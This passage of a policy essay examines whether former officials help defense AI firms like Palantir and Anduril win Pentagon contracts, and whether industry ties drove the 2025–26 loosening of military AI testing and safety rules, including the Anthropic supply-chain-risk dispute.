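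The Council on Foreign Relations takes a middle position on speed. It accepts that falling behind is now the greater risk, but warns that reform will fail if it undermines the testing of new weapons. Brose listed testing among the burdens, and Hegseth promised to streamline it.

### Evidence that would separate influence from shared belief

Sankar wrote in his essay that the government cut defense spending by 67 percent after the Cold War, a figure that could help trace copying. CSIS's *What to Expect from Secretary Hegseth’s November 7 Speech* describes a drop from well over 5 percent of national output to less than 3 percent, a fall of roughly half. Sankar may have meant weapons purchases alone. If a Pentagon paper repeated the 67 percent figure with the same loose description, that would be better evidence of borrowing than a dozen references to the arsenal of democracy, because two people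 are unlikely to make the same odd mistake independently.

Drafts of official documents would be even better evidence. If a company sent a sentence to a drafter and it appeared in the official draft the following week, that would show that the company influenced the text, whatever the drafter already believed about China. It would show that the company changed the policy only if earlier drafts had taken a different position.

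A researcher could test whether a financial stake changes a person's judgment by comparing dated forecasts about China that officials made before and after taking industry jobs with forecasts by colleagues of the same rank and access who went elsewhere. If the two groups agreed in office and disagreed only later, the jobs would be a likely cause. If they already disagreed in office, the industry was hiring people who shared its view. Many of the forecasts are classified, so intelligence agencies are better placed than any university to do this study.

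## Do former officials help AI companies win contracts?

Companies tend to win more government contracts after they hire former officials. Economists have found this pattern among both venture-backed start-ups and large corporations, though none of their studies covers defense AI companies specifically. The reason is less clear. A former official may know how to write a good bid, may be able to get an old colleague on the phone, or may have joined a company that was about to win anyway. Palantir and Anduril have grown very fast, but war, a rising budget and looser purchasing rules would probably have helped them whoever they had hired.

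### Start-ups and the 2019 government shutdown

The research closest to the defense AI business is a working paper on venture capital. In *From D.C. to VC*, Eliet-Doillet (2025) traced 416 people who moved from the federal government to 340 venture firms. They served as lead partner on an investment or as the venture firm's board representative for 1,057 start-ups. She matched the start-ups to federal records of grants and contracts from eight agencies, including the Defense Department.

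Half of these people had spent no more than about two years in government, and most were not retired generals. Many came from In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' investment fund.

A simple comparison favors start-ups with former officials. Before the investment, the median start-up's federal awards equaled about 3 percent of the money raised in the round, whether or not a former official took part. In the five years afterward, the figure rose to 4.5 percent for start-ups without a former official and 10 percent for those with one. These medians apparently cover only start-ups that had some federal money. But the officials may not have caused the difference. A venture firm may put a former official on a board because a contract is close, or former officials may join the venture firms that pick the best companies.

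Eliet-Doillet needed a reason for officials to change jobs that had nothing to do with any start-up's prospects. She used the shutdown that began on December 22, 2018, when a dispute over money for a border wall closed nine departments for 35 days. About 800,000 federal employees missed two paychecks, and some of those with good offers elsewhere quit. Her method has four steps:

1. For each agency, she counted how many more white-collar employees left in early 2019 than in the same months of the previous three years.
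2. She worked out which industries each agency bought from in 2018.
3. She gave each start-up a score, which was high if the agencies that lost many people also bought a lot from its industry.
4. She checked whether start-ups with high scores were more likely to end up with a former official, and whether those start-ups went on to win more federal money.

The score depends on a budget fight, so a start-up's quality should not affect it. If high-scoring start-ups win more contracts, the extra former officials are the likely cause. This inference holds only if the shutdown didn't affect contract awards in some other way. For example, an agency that lost many of its staff might also have bought less, or bought differently, from the same industries.

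Among 601 deals in the year after the shutdown began, having a former official added between $0.8 million and $1.1 million in federal awards over five years. That is about four times the $0.26 million that start-ups in the wider sample had received on average in the five years before their deals, but the average is misleading because at least three-quarters of them had received nothing. Most of the gain probably went to a minority that won several million dollars each.

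The Defense Department was not among the nine departments that closed, so the estimate rests mainly on people leaving agencies such as Homeland Security and NASA. Only 5 percent of the start-ups in the wider sample were in defense, aerospace or energy infrastructure. Knowing the Pentagon's procedures might be worth more than the estimate, since they are unusually complicated and the Pentagon's budget is far larger, but the study can't be used to test this.

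Eliet-Doillet also looked at timing. If companies hired officials as a reward for past favors, awards should rise before the hire, but they rose mostly afterward. A start-up's chance of winning at least one award was 17 to 29 percentage points higher in each of the three years after the hire. It was also about 10 points higher two years before the hire, a difference that is statistically significant in her table, although her text describes the earlier years as insignificant. This early rise does not show up clearly in awards from the official's own former agency, so it is poor evidence of favors. Officials may have been drawn to start-ups that were already doing well with the government.

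Start-ups with a former official were also 8 percentage points more likely to raise another round of investment, but no more likely to go public or to sell for more than their investors had put in. The 8-point difference comes from a comparison of 6,647 deals that does not use the shutdown, so it could reflect officials choosing stronger companies.

Start-ups whose main customer is the government waited slightly longer before their next funding round when they won larger awards. A contract seems to let such a company postpone raising money from investors, which is what a defense start-up in the Valley of Death needs.

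### Skill or access?

Eliet-Doillet's most informative test uses the law that bars former senior officials from contacting their old office on someone else's behalf for a year. During that year, they can still explain to a start-up how to write a bid and call other offices, even in the same department.

She recorded when each start-up won its first award after the hire and which office made it. Start-ups won almost no awards from the official's former office during the ban and began winning them once it ended. They won awards from other offices in the same department, and from other departments, while the ban was still in force.

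The simplest explanation is that being allowed to make contact helps. If only know-how mattered, the official's old office should have been among the first to buy, because the official knows it best. Purchasing rules are also much the same across a department, so a skill that works in one office should work in the next. The location of the gains is also consistent with this explanation. About 58 percent of the increase in award value in the year after the hire came from the official's former department, and 40 percent from the same agency within it.

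The test has weaknesses. The median gap between leaving government and joining a venture firm was 1.8 years, so the one-year ban had already run out for more than half of these people when they arrived. The result for the ban year therefore depends on the minority who moved quickly, and because most start-ups never win an award, a year without awards from one particular office could be partly luck. Eliet-Doillet also applied the ban to everyone, although the law imposes it only on senior people.

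Caution could also explain the delay. An office might hesitate to sign with a company whose investor was recently a colleague, or the company's lawyers might advise it to wait before bidding. In either case, the ban would have delayed the award even if no one called the office after the ban ended.

Eliet-Doillet puts more weight on the officials' skill than on their connections. Few of the people she studied brought only government experience, and most had also worked on investments or knew the start-up's technology. The gains went mainly to start-ups that the venture firm backed after the official joined, so she concludes that the officials are good at picking companies. If connections were enough, they could have helped the companies the firm already owned just as much.

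This is a fair argument, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the rise in awards. The difference between newer and older companies barely passes a lenient statistical test. The paper gives the gain in dollars, but the regression behind it estimates proportional changes, so the direction of the gain is more reliable than its size. A former official who chooses a company because their old office wants its product is using something between skill and access.

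Radiant, a maker of portable nuclear reactors, shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a former official's connections from that of her expertise. Rachel Slaybaugh, a nuclear scientist, first dealt with the company while running a research program at the Energy Department. In 2022 she joined the venture firm DCVC and helped lead an investment in Radiant, which until then had won one $50,000 Air Force contract. The next year Radiant received about $1.3 million from the Air Force and a similar sum from the Energy Department. Slaybaugh had worked for the Energy Department but not the Air Force, and she was well qualified to judge the design. The paper does not suggest that she did anything improper.

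For taxpayers, the difference matters most when a competitor has a better product. A former official who helps a start-up write a clear bid improves the competition, while one who gets it a private hearing may help it beat that competitor. Rhombus Power's chief executive sought access by asking an adviser to call a commander. Eliet-Doillet had no data on whether the products worked, so she could not check whether the money from the extra awards was well spent.

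### Large companies win more, and then charge more

The pattern is similar at large corporations, and the cost to the government is clearer. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, collected the career histories of about 420,000 people who held top corporate jobs at nearly 13,000 companies between 2000 and 2018. More than half of the companies had at least one such person who had worked for a federal agency.

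They then followed each pair of a company and an agency, such as Boeing and the Navy, from year to year, and compared the years around a hire from that agency with earlier years. They adjusted for other changes at the company and for changes in what the agency bought from that industry, so a boom at Boeing or a rise in the Navy's budget can't explain their results. But a decision by Boeing to pursue Navy work, and to hire a Navy official as part of the plan, could still explain them.

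A company was about 82 percent more likely to win a contract from an agency in the year after hiring someone who had left that agency within the past two years. The increase is about two percentage points, because the starting chance for a typical company and agency was under 3 percent a year. Companies gained nothing from hiring officials who had been out of government for longer than two years. This fits WestExec's emphasis on people who left government recently, but it doesn't show whether contacts or knowledge of procedures helped the companies, since both go out of date.

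Companies were also 75 percent more likely to win a contract in the year before the hire. That could mean officials were steering work to their future employers, as has happened before. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force purchasing official, went to prison for inflating the price of a $23.5 billion deal to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing, which later employed her.

Emery and Faccio suggest a more innocent explanation, that a company with a new contract hires someone to help run it. When they compared the companies with similar ones that made no such hires, the rise before the hire shrank and lost its statistical significance, while the rise afterward held up. They also checked presidential appointees, who have the most power to do favors, and found no increase before those people changed jobs. That check adds little reassurance because its estimates are so imprecise that they could have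 missed an effect several times larger than the one in the main results.

The findings on price are more troubling. Contracts that a company signed while a recent official held one of its top jobs were more than twice as likely to go up in price later, though this happens to only about 1 percent of all contracts. When the price did go up, it rose by 24 percent more than on the same company's earlier contracts with that agency.

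The effect was strongest in simple, fixed-price contracts, where unexpected costs should be rarest. Emery and Faccio suggest that some companies bid low to win, expecting to renegotiate, and that a former official knows how to do this. Prices can also rise because an agency asks for extra work, but it is hard to see why agencies would ask for more of it only from companies that had just hired one of their officials.

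*New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), a summary for general readers, puts the added cost at nearly $30 billion over the period. That is around 2.5 percent of the roughly $1.2 trillion in contracts that the 15 highest-spending agencies signed with these companies.

Fixed prices are the usual remedy for the cost overruns that Christian Brose of Anduril complained about to Congress. These results suggest that fixed prices don't fully solve the problem when the supplier knows the buyer's habits well.

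### What investors expect

Share prices offer another way to measure what a connection is worth. Economists compare a company's share price on the day of an announcement with the price that the whole market's movement would predict, and attribute the difference to the news. *The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2012) applies this method to Pentagon posts that need Senate confirmation, from the first President Bush's administration to Obama's. It covers 85 cases in which someone with a recent tie to a listed company took such a post, and 85 in which a company hired someone who had held one.

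A company's shares rose about 0.8 percent more than the market when one of its people got a Pentagon job. The gain was larger for top posts and for appointments that investors had not expected. When a company hired a former appointee, its shares rose about 0.8 percent in a day, or 1 percent over two days, though this result is statistically weaker.

Investors seem to have expected appointments to benefit the appointee's own company, not the whole industry. If a president picks a missile executive, investors might infer that the Pentagon plans to buy more missiles, but that would raise other missile makers' share prices too. The published version of *The value of the revolving door* (Luechinger and Moser 2014) found no effect on close competitors.

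Luechinger and Moser take this as a sign that conflicts of interest matter even in a country with strong institutions. Investors might instead expect a company to understand its customer better. They can also be wrong, since share prices reflect what they expect to happen.

Other research on American politicians is mixed. Luechinger and Moser cite a 2006 study by Fisman and colleagues that found no significant reaction to important news about Vice President Dick Cheney among companies linked to him. They also cite Goldman, Rocholl and So, who found that companies with former politicians on their boards saw their government contracts grow faster after a change in the political landscape. This suggests that connections helped, since an election doesn't change what a board member knows about purchasing.

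Koch, Luechinger and Moser, in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door*, studied business leaders who joined Trump's first-term cabinet or Biden's. They used betting markets to estimate how strongly investors already expected each nomination, because share prices already reflect expected gains. Share prices rose strongly for the nominees' companies and fell modestly for those of the runners-up. Few cabinet jobs involve buying weapons, so this is evidence about political connections in general.

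In defense AI, it is hard to use share prices to measure what hiring a former official is worth to a company, because Anduril, Shield AI and most of the others are not publicly traded. Palantir is, and investors valued it at $324 billion in February 2026. A 0.8 percent rise would be worth about $2.6 billion, but Palantir's shares probably move by that much on many ordinary days, so the effect of one hire would be impossible to detect.

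In September 2025, the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former Anduril employee, as under secretary of the Army, a job that includes the Army's purchasing strategy. Six months later, Anduril won its $20 billion Army agreement. According to Toh and Ayoub, Obadal has said he will stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances and give up his remaining stock. The timing alone is weak evidence that his appointment helped Anduril, since the company was already winning large Army contracts. The Army's record of who took part in the decision would show whether he kept his promise to stay out of such matters.

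### How fast Palantir and Anduril have grown

Toh and Ayoub of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, measured growth among the 100 contractors with the most defense revenue in 2025. Anduril's defense revenue typically grew by 143 percent a year between 2016 and 2025, the fastest of the 100. Palantir ranked fifth, at 54 percent.

Palantir first passed $10 million a year in 2011, when it took in $15 million, and Anduril did so in 2019 with $27 million. Anduril grew from $27 million to $912 million in six years, but a company with $27 million can double far more easily than one the size of Lockheed Martin. To allow for this, Toh and Ayoub compared each company with the 20 contractors closest to it in size in the year it first passed $10 million. By 2025, Palantir and Anduril had far outgrown those contractors.

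Silicon Valley connections don't seem to explain all the fast growth on the list. Diehl Defence, a German missile maker, grew almost as fast as Anduril, and at least four of the ten fastest-growing contractors are construction companies. None of them fits the usual story about venture capital and AI, though nobody has counted how many former officials they employ. The ranking also covers only contractors that were large in 2025, so it leaves out any start-up that hired former officials and went bankrupt.

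The dates of well-known hires are also weak evidence of whether former officials help win contracts. Palantir's defense business had been growing for more than a decade when former congressman Mike Gallagher joined in 2024. Anduril passed $10 million the year after Brose left the Senate staff, but the company started only in 2017, so nearly all of its growth would have followed almost any early hire.

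Palantir also spent about twice as much on lobbying in 2025 as in 2020, and Anduril spent about three times as much. The traditional contractors spend more in total but much less per dollar they earn from the Pentagon.

| Company | Defense revenue, fiscal 2025 | Lobbying, 2025 | Lobbying per $1,000 of defense revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir | $903 million | $4.4 million | $4.90 |
| Anduril | $912 million | $1.7 million | $1.90 |
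| RTX | $35 billion | $10.6 million | $0.30 |
| Lockheed Martin | $76 billion | $11.7 million | $0.15 |

The last column is a rough guide, because these companies lobby on other subjects too and Palantir sells to civilian agencies. Newcomers may need to spend more because the older companies have support that doesn't appear in lobbying reports. The traditional contractors have spread their factories across many congressional districts, which gives lawmakers a reason to defend the contractors' programs. California-based Anduril may be copying this. It has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island.

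Lobbying can also result from growth instead of causing it, because a company with $900 million in contracts has much more to protect than one with $27 million.

### Nine AI companies and flexible contracts

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists also found that the Pentagon set aside more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for work with the nine AI companies whose lobbying it analyzed. Each company had recently won an award from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a company that had. The $5.8 billion is a small part of the department's budget of nearly $1 trillion, but the contracts allow it to spend much more.

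Between 2022 and 2024, the nine companies and their employees increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60 percent. Political giving generally rises in a presidential election year, so some of this increase would probably have happened anyway. The Bulletin did not compare the nine with AI companies that gave nothing. Its figures show that the companies gave money to lawmakers and received money from the government, but not that the contributions brought in contracts. Bernice Yeung, who wrote the article, discloses that she has joined a copyright settlement with Anthropic, which also works with the military, and expects about $3,000 for each book covered.

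Changes in how the Pentagon buys are a more likely explanation for the growth. It made about 1,700 awards through other transaction agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The value of production deals that follow a successful prototype rose from $1.2 billion in 2021 to $2.2 billion in 2024. These agreements suit companies without the accounting systems that standard contracts require, whether or not those companies employ former officials.

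These agreements also leave more room for a former official to help. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Obama, encouraged their use in some cases but told the Bulletin that they are a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals and have "a potential for abuse." It is unclear how far a losing company can challenge an award in court. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the department did not know how many of these agreements it had or what they were worth.

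Eliet-Doillet took contract data from USASpending, a public database, as did Emery and Faccio. According to the Bulletin, the database doesn't include other transaction agreements. Contracts funded from intelligence budgets are missing too. Both studies therefore leave out two of the main ways that AI companies sell to the military, including the one in which personal relationships could matter most. If former officials help more with these agreements than with ordinary contracts, the published estimates are too low for defense AI.

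### War, money and better products

Demand for these companies' products has risen sharply. Clayton Williams, a venture capitalist, told the journalist Sharon Weinberger that five years earlier every drone company he had was trying to sell deliveries to Walmart. "Today they're military-first," he said, with 90 percent of their revenue coming from the military. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes him in a review of her book to argue that military money is pulling technology companies away from ordinary customers. On this account, companies hired people who knew the Pentagon because it had started buying their products.

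The Defense Department asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, and its total budget grew by more than 13 percent in a year. Venture investment in defense technology rose from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025, according to figures the Bulletin cites from the research firm PitchBook. With that much capital, a company can build a product before it has a contract and then offer it to the military.

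Demand explains why the whole sector grew, but not why one drone maker won an award and another did not. A former official would be most likely to make a difference in that choice between companies. The Pentagon could check whether companies with former officials won more often among pitches that evaluators at the Defense Innovation Unit rated about equally.

Some of Anduril's growth came from a competitor's failure. The Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that combine augmented reality with AI. Microsoft did not produce an effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to Anduril. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's co-founder, had made virtual reality headsets for video games before he made weapons, so his company was an obvious candidate for the work.

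Every branch of the armed forces has bought Palantir's software, and customers have kept ordering more. In 2025 the Army combined 75 separate agreements with the company into one worth up to $10 billion over ten years. These repeat orders are some evidence that soldiers find the product useful, but customers may also stay because moving years of data to another supplier is expensive. Palantir now earns money from some rivals' contracts too, because Saildrone and Shield AI use its technology in their products. That makes it harder to compare companies with former officials to companies without them.

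Palantir's early history supports more than one explanation. It had to sue the Army in 2016 to win a contract, which a company with strong enough connections would not have needed to do. But In-Q-Tel had put about $2 million into its first funding round, years before the company had any significant defense revenue. Because Palantir has had a link to the intelligence agencies almost from the start, its later growth can't be compared with an earlier period without one.

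## Have these ties changed the safety rules for military AI?

The Pentagon loosened its safety rules for AI in 2025 and 2026, and some of the officials involved came from the technology industry. Companies had publicly asked for faster testing and fewer approvals, but there is no public record of an official dropping a particular safety rule at a company's request. The biggest fight over the rules also doesn't fit a simple account of industry controlling the officials who oversee it, because Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted stricter limits than the Pentagon did, and the Pentagon blacklisted it.

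### The rules before 2025

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised by the Biden administration in January 2023. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. The directive does not ban the weapons or require a person to approve each shot.

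Every weapon goes through tests and reviews, but senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the military deploys it, unless it qualifies for one of several exemptions, according to the Department of Defense. The under secretary for research and engineering, now Emil Michael, is one of the officials who must agree before development.

The directive also requires that weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow someone to stop them, according to a letter from Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The directive itself, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, says any AI in them must be consistent with the Pentagon's AI ethics principles. It is hard to tell how strict these rules are in practice. The department has said little about which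 weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop (2026), so outsiders don't know whether it has ever stopped one.

The ethics principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 call for AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Equitable" means taking steps to reduce unintended bias, and "governable" covers the off switch that the Defense Innovation Board had proposed.

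In October 2024 President Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security. An accompanying framework prohibited a few uses, such as taking humans out of decisions on nuclear weapons, and required agencies to assess and test AI before relying on it for other high-risk uses.

Independent testing is much older. In 1983 Congress created an office for operational test and evaluation, which checks whether weapons work under realistic conditions and reports to both lawmakers and the defense secretary. The law requires these tests before major weapons enter full production.

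### What changed in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to stop using contractors. He wrote that a review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Congress did not change the office's legal duties, which about half as many people now carry out. The cuts probably matter more for AI than for missiles. A missile's design stays much the same for years after testers approve it, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and each new one needs its own tests.

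The same year, the department began dismantling a program Lloyd Austin had set up in 2022 to reduce civilian casualties, and most of its staff left or moved to other work. Their job was to study why past strikes had killed civilians, not to test software, but the military needs to know those causes to judge whether a targeting tool makes such mistakes more or less likely.

Hegseth then signed a new AI strategy on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). In it, he listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" that slow the use of AI, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. He told Michael to set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning any that Congress has not written into law.

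The board can't waive the operational tests that Congress requires for major weapons. But the senior review of autonomous weapons is only department policy, so the strategy's wording might allow the board to waive it. Michael would then be in charge of waiving a review in which he has a vote. There is no sign that the board has done this, but it doesn't seem to publish a list of its waivers.

Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. That leaves little time for the security tests and evaluations that the department and cloud companies run on each new model. Military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

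The strategy leaves out the 2020 ethics principles, as Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* pointed out. Under the heading "Responsible AI", Hegseth instead rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract within 180 days. Three days later, he explained the change in a speech at SpaceX, saying "Gone are the days of equitable AI," as quoted in Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Responsible AI now meant truthful systems that the military uses securely and within the law.

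Hegseth did not formally cancel the principles, and the 2023 directive still applies them to weapons. But he ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Defense One warned that commanders could interpret the combination of old guidance and new strategy in different ways, since the strategy doesn't explicitly drop the Pentagon's old preference for human control.

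President Trump went further on June 5, 2026, with a national security memorandum that reversed several of Biden's oversight requirements and ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09. The update was due by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules.

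Much will depend on how the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon, which people still disagree about. Tan (2026) argues for a modest update in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. A narrower definition would let more weapons skip the senior review, even if the review itself stayed in place. Gallego asked Hegseth how he would reduce the risks if the new version of the rules shortened testing or limited human judgment. A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress made them law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

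### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

According to *Hegseth to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Klepper, Ott and Toropin, 2026), Anthropic was the first AI company approved for the military's classified networks, where it worked with partners such as Palantir. In July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these contractual limits and could not see what the military typed into Claude.

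That autumn, officials told Anthropic to drop its limits and let the department and its contractors use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed those two with Michael by email for three months. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Amodei argued that the law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

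The Pentagon's spokesperson, Sean Parnell, replied that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans", which is illegal, and did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The disagreement was therefore over who should decide. Hegseth thought that a private supplier should not have a veto over military operations, which is a reasonable position in a democracy. Amodei worried that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is out of date. It is weaker still where it depends on policies the Pentagon can rewrite, as it is now doing with Directive 3000.09.

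Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for steering industry for national defense, to force it to provide Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on February 26.

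The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. Michael made the formal case against Anthropic in a four-page memo dated March 2, writing that the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of its technology in an operation. According to news reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about Claude's role in the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object.

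Anthropic challenged the label in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the results differ.

On August 27 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. She set aside the label, which the government had applied under a procurement law covering the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Government lawyers had already conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hidden. The judge also noted that Michael emailed Amodei about the contract on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally approved the label, and wrote "I think we are very close here". Officials were still discussing joint work on Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in sensitive areas.

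On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a broader 2018 law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude so it would not perform tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorized (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic had said it had no remote off switch. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that Anthropic's good motives did not matter under the 2018 law.

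Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, and that openly enforcing a contract term was neither. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

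The 2018 label is therefore still in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed smaller panels that sided with the executive branch (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

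The effect on safety limits doesn't depend entirely on the outcome. Google and Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the "all lawful" standard, according to an analyst whom Klepper and colleagues quote. Any supplier that now wants its own limits knows that asking for them could lead to years in court, even if it wins.

### Who asked for the changes, and who gained?

The link between industry and each change below is "documented" if a record shows that a company, or an official with a financial stake in one, took part in the decision. It is "plausible" if companies had publicly asked for something similar beforehand, and "absent" if there is no public evidence of either.

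| Change | Who asked, and their interest | Who decided, and their reasons | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing office cut, 2025 | Christian Brose of Anduril, which sells weapons that need testing, had complained of testing burdens | Hegseth, for speed and savings | Plausible |
| Civilian-harm program dismantled, 2025 | No company known | Hegseth's department, which wanted fewer constraints on commanders | Absent |
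| Barrier Removal Board, 2026 | Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which sells software, had called for fewer buying rules | Hegseth, for speed; Michael, a former technology investor, set it up | Plausible |
| Ethics principles left out, 2026 | No company known | Hegseth, who objected to "equitable AI" | Absent |
| "Any lawful use" clause, 2026 | No company known; several accepted it | Hegseth, to keep suppliers from limiting operations | Absent |
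| Label on Anthropic, 2026 | No company known; rivals could gain contracts | Hegseth, relying partly on a memo by Michael, who had reported shares in an AI company | Documented |
| Update of Directive 3000.09, ordered 2026 | No company known | Trump, to speed up the use of AI | Absent |

It is plausible that these ties contributed to the testing cuts, but the case is fairly weak. Brose complained to Congress five months before Hegseth acted, but his complaint was about burdens on weapons makers in general, and the armed services have resented the testing office for decades, under presidents of both parties. Records of Anduril's contacts with the people who drafted Hegseth's order would be much better evidence than the timing.

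Industry's role in the January strategy is easier to see after its publication than before. Sankar praised the strategy in his Hudson Institute article. Hegseth presented it at SpaceX, where he thanked Musk, promised to remove barriers to buying AI, and said that Musk's chatbot Grok would join the military's AI platform. SpaceX is a military supplier, so the tie is clear, but it doesn't show that Musk or anyone at his companies helped write the strategy. Hegseth's hostility to diversity programs is enough to explain the attack on "equitable AI".

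Hegseth, who came from television, and Trump, who also came from outside the AI business, pushed for looser rules at least as hard as Michael did. Support for looser rules therefore doesn't by itself point to officials' ties to technology companies. Companies may still have influenced Hegseth and Trump indirectly. Emile Ayoub of the Brennan Center told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that industry has become influential partly by "framing too much regulation as a national security liability".

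Michael's shares are the closest thing to a direct conflict of interest. He had a multimillion-dollar stake in a competitor of Anthropic, according to financial disclosures that the investigative outlet The Lever described in Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026). Gizmodo identified the company as Perplexity and reported that the disclosure dated from when Michael took office, so he may have sold the shares since. Perplexity is not a straightforward rival, and would not obviously gain from Anthropic's troubles, because its AI search engine has offered customers Claude alongside other models.

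Michael's behavior also doesn't fit well with a plan to help a competitor. He was still trying to reach a deal with Amodei after the label was in place. Lazarus (2026) reports that he accused Amodei of having a "God complex" and said that no private company should dictate the military's options. A department spokesperson defended Michael's work to Lazarus. Records of a sale or a recusal would settle whether he had a conflict at the time, but not whether the shares affected his judgment.

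Anthropic also has ties to former officials. It hired several from the Biden administration soon after Trump returned to office, and later added Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, to its board. Yet Anthropic opposed looser rules, so hiring former officials doesn't always lead a company to push for them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from former service secretaries, retired senior officers and former national security officials. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in a personal capacity.

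Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, so a public stand on safety may be good for its business. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Strict rules can help a company that already meets them, but in this case the strategy would have been expensive, since Anthropic gave evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

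Industry Trade Associations (2026), a court brief from four technology trade groups, also supported Anthropic. The groups' members had reasons to favor either side on this rule, because they want military contracts but also have an interest in being able to refuse terms without the government calling them a security threat. Former officials are on each side, which suggests that an official's current employer and own convictions matter more than having changed jobs.

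### The case for speed and the evidence on untested systems

Hegseth made the case for speed most directly in the January strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how reliably an AI system does what its users and makers intend. When the strategy came out, Michael said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, argues that responsible investment in defense technology is critical "to our ability to deter unnecessary wars".

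These slogans have a good argument behind them. Soldiers can die for lack of a useful tool, and a long test of an AI model may be out of date by the time it ends. Hegseth also wants units to try new systems in the field and report back within days. This is a kind of testing, and probably the best kind for office software.

He asked for the same urgency everywhere, even though the strategy's seven lead projects include both a chatbot for three million staff and AI agents for "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Someone can correct a chatbot's mistake in a memo. Field trials of weapons also find errors, but those errors may already have killed people, and rare failures may not appear until the military uses the system on a large scale.

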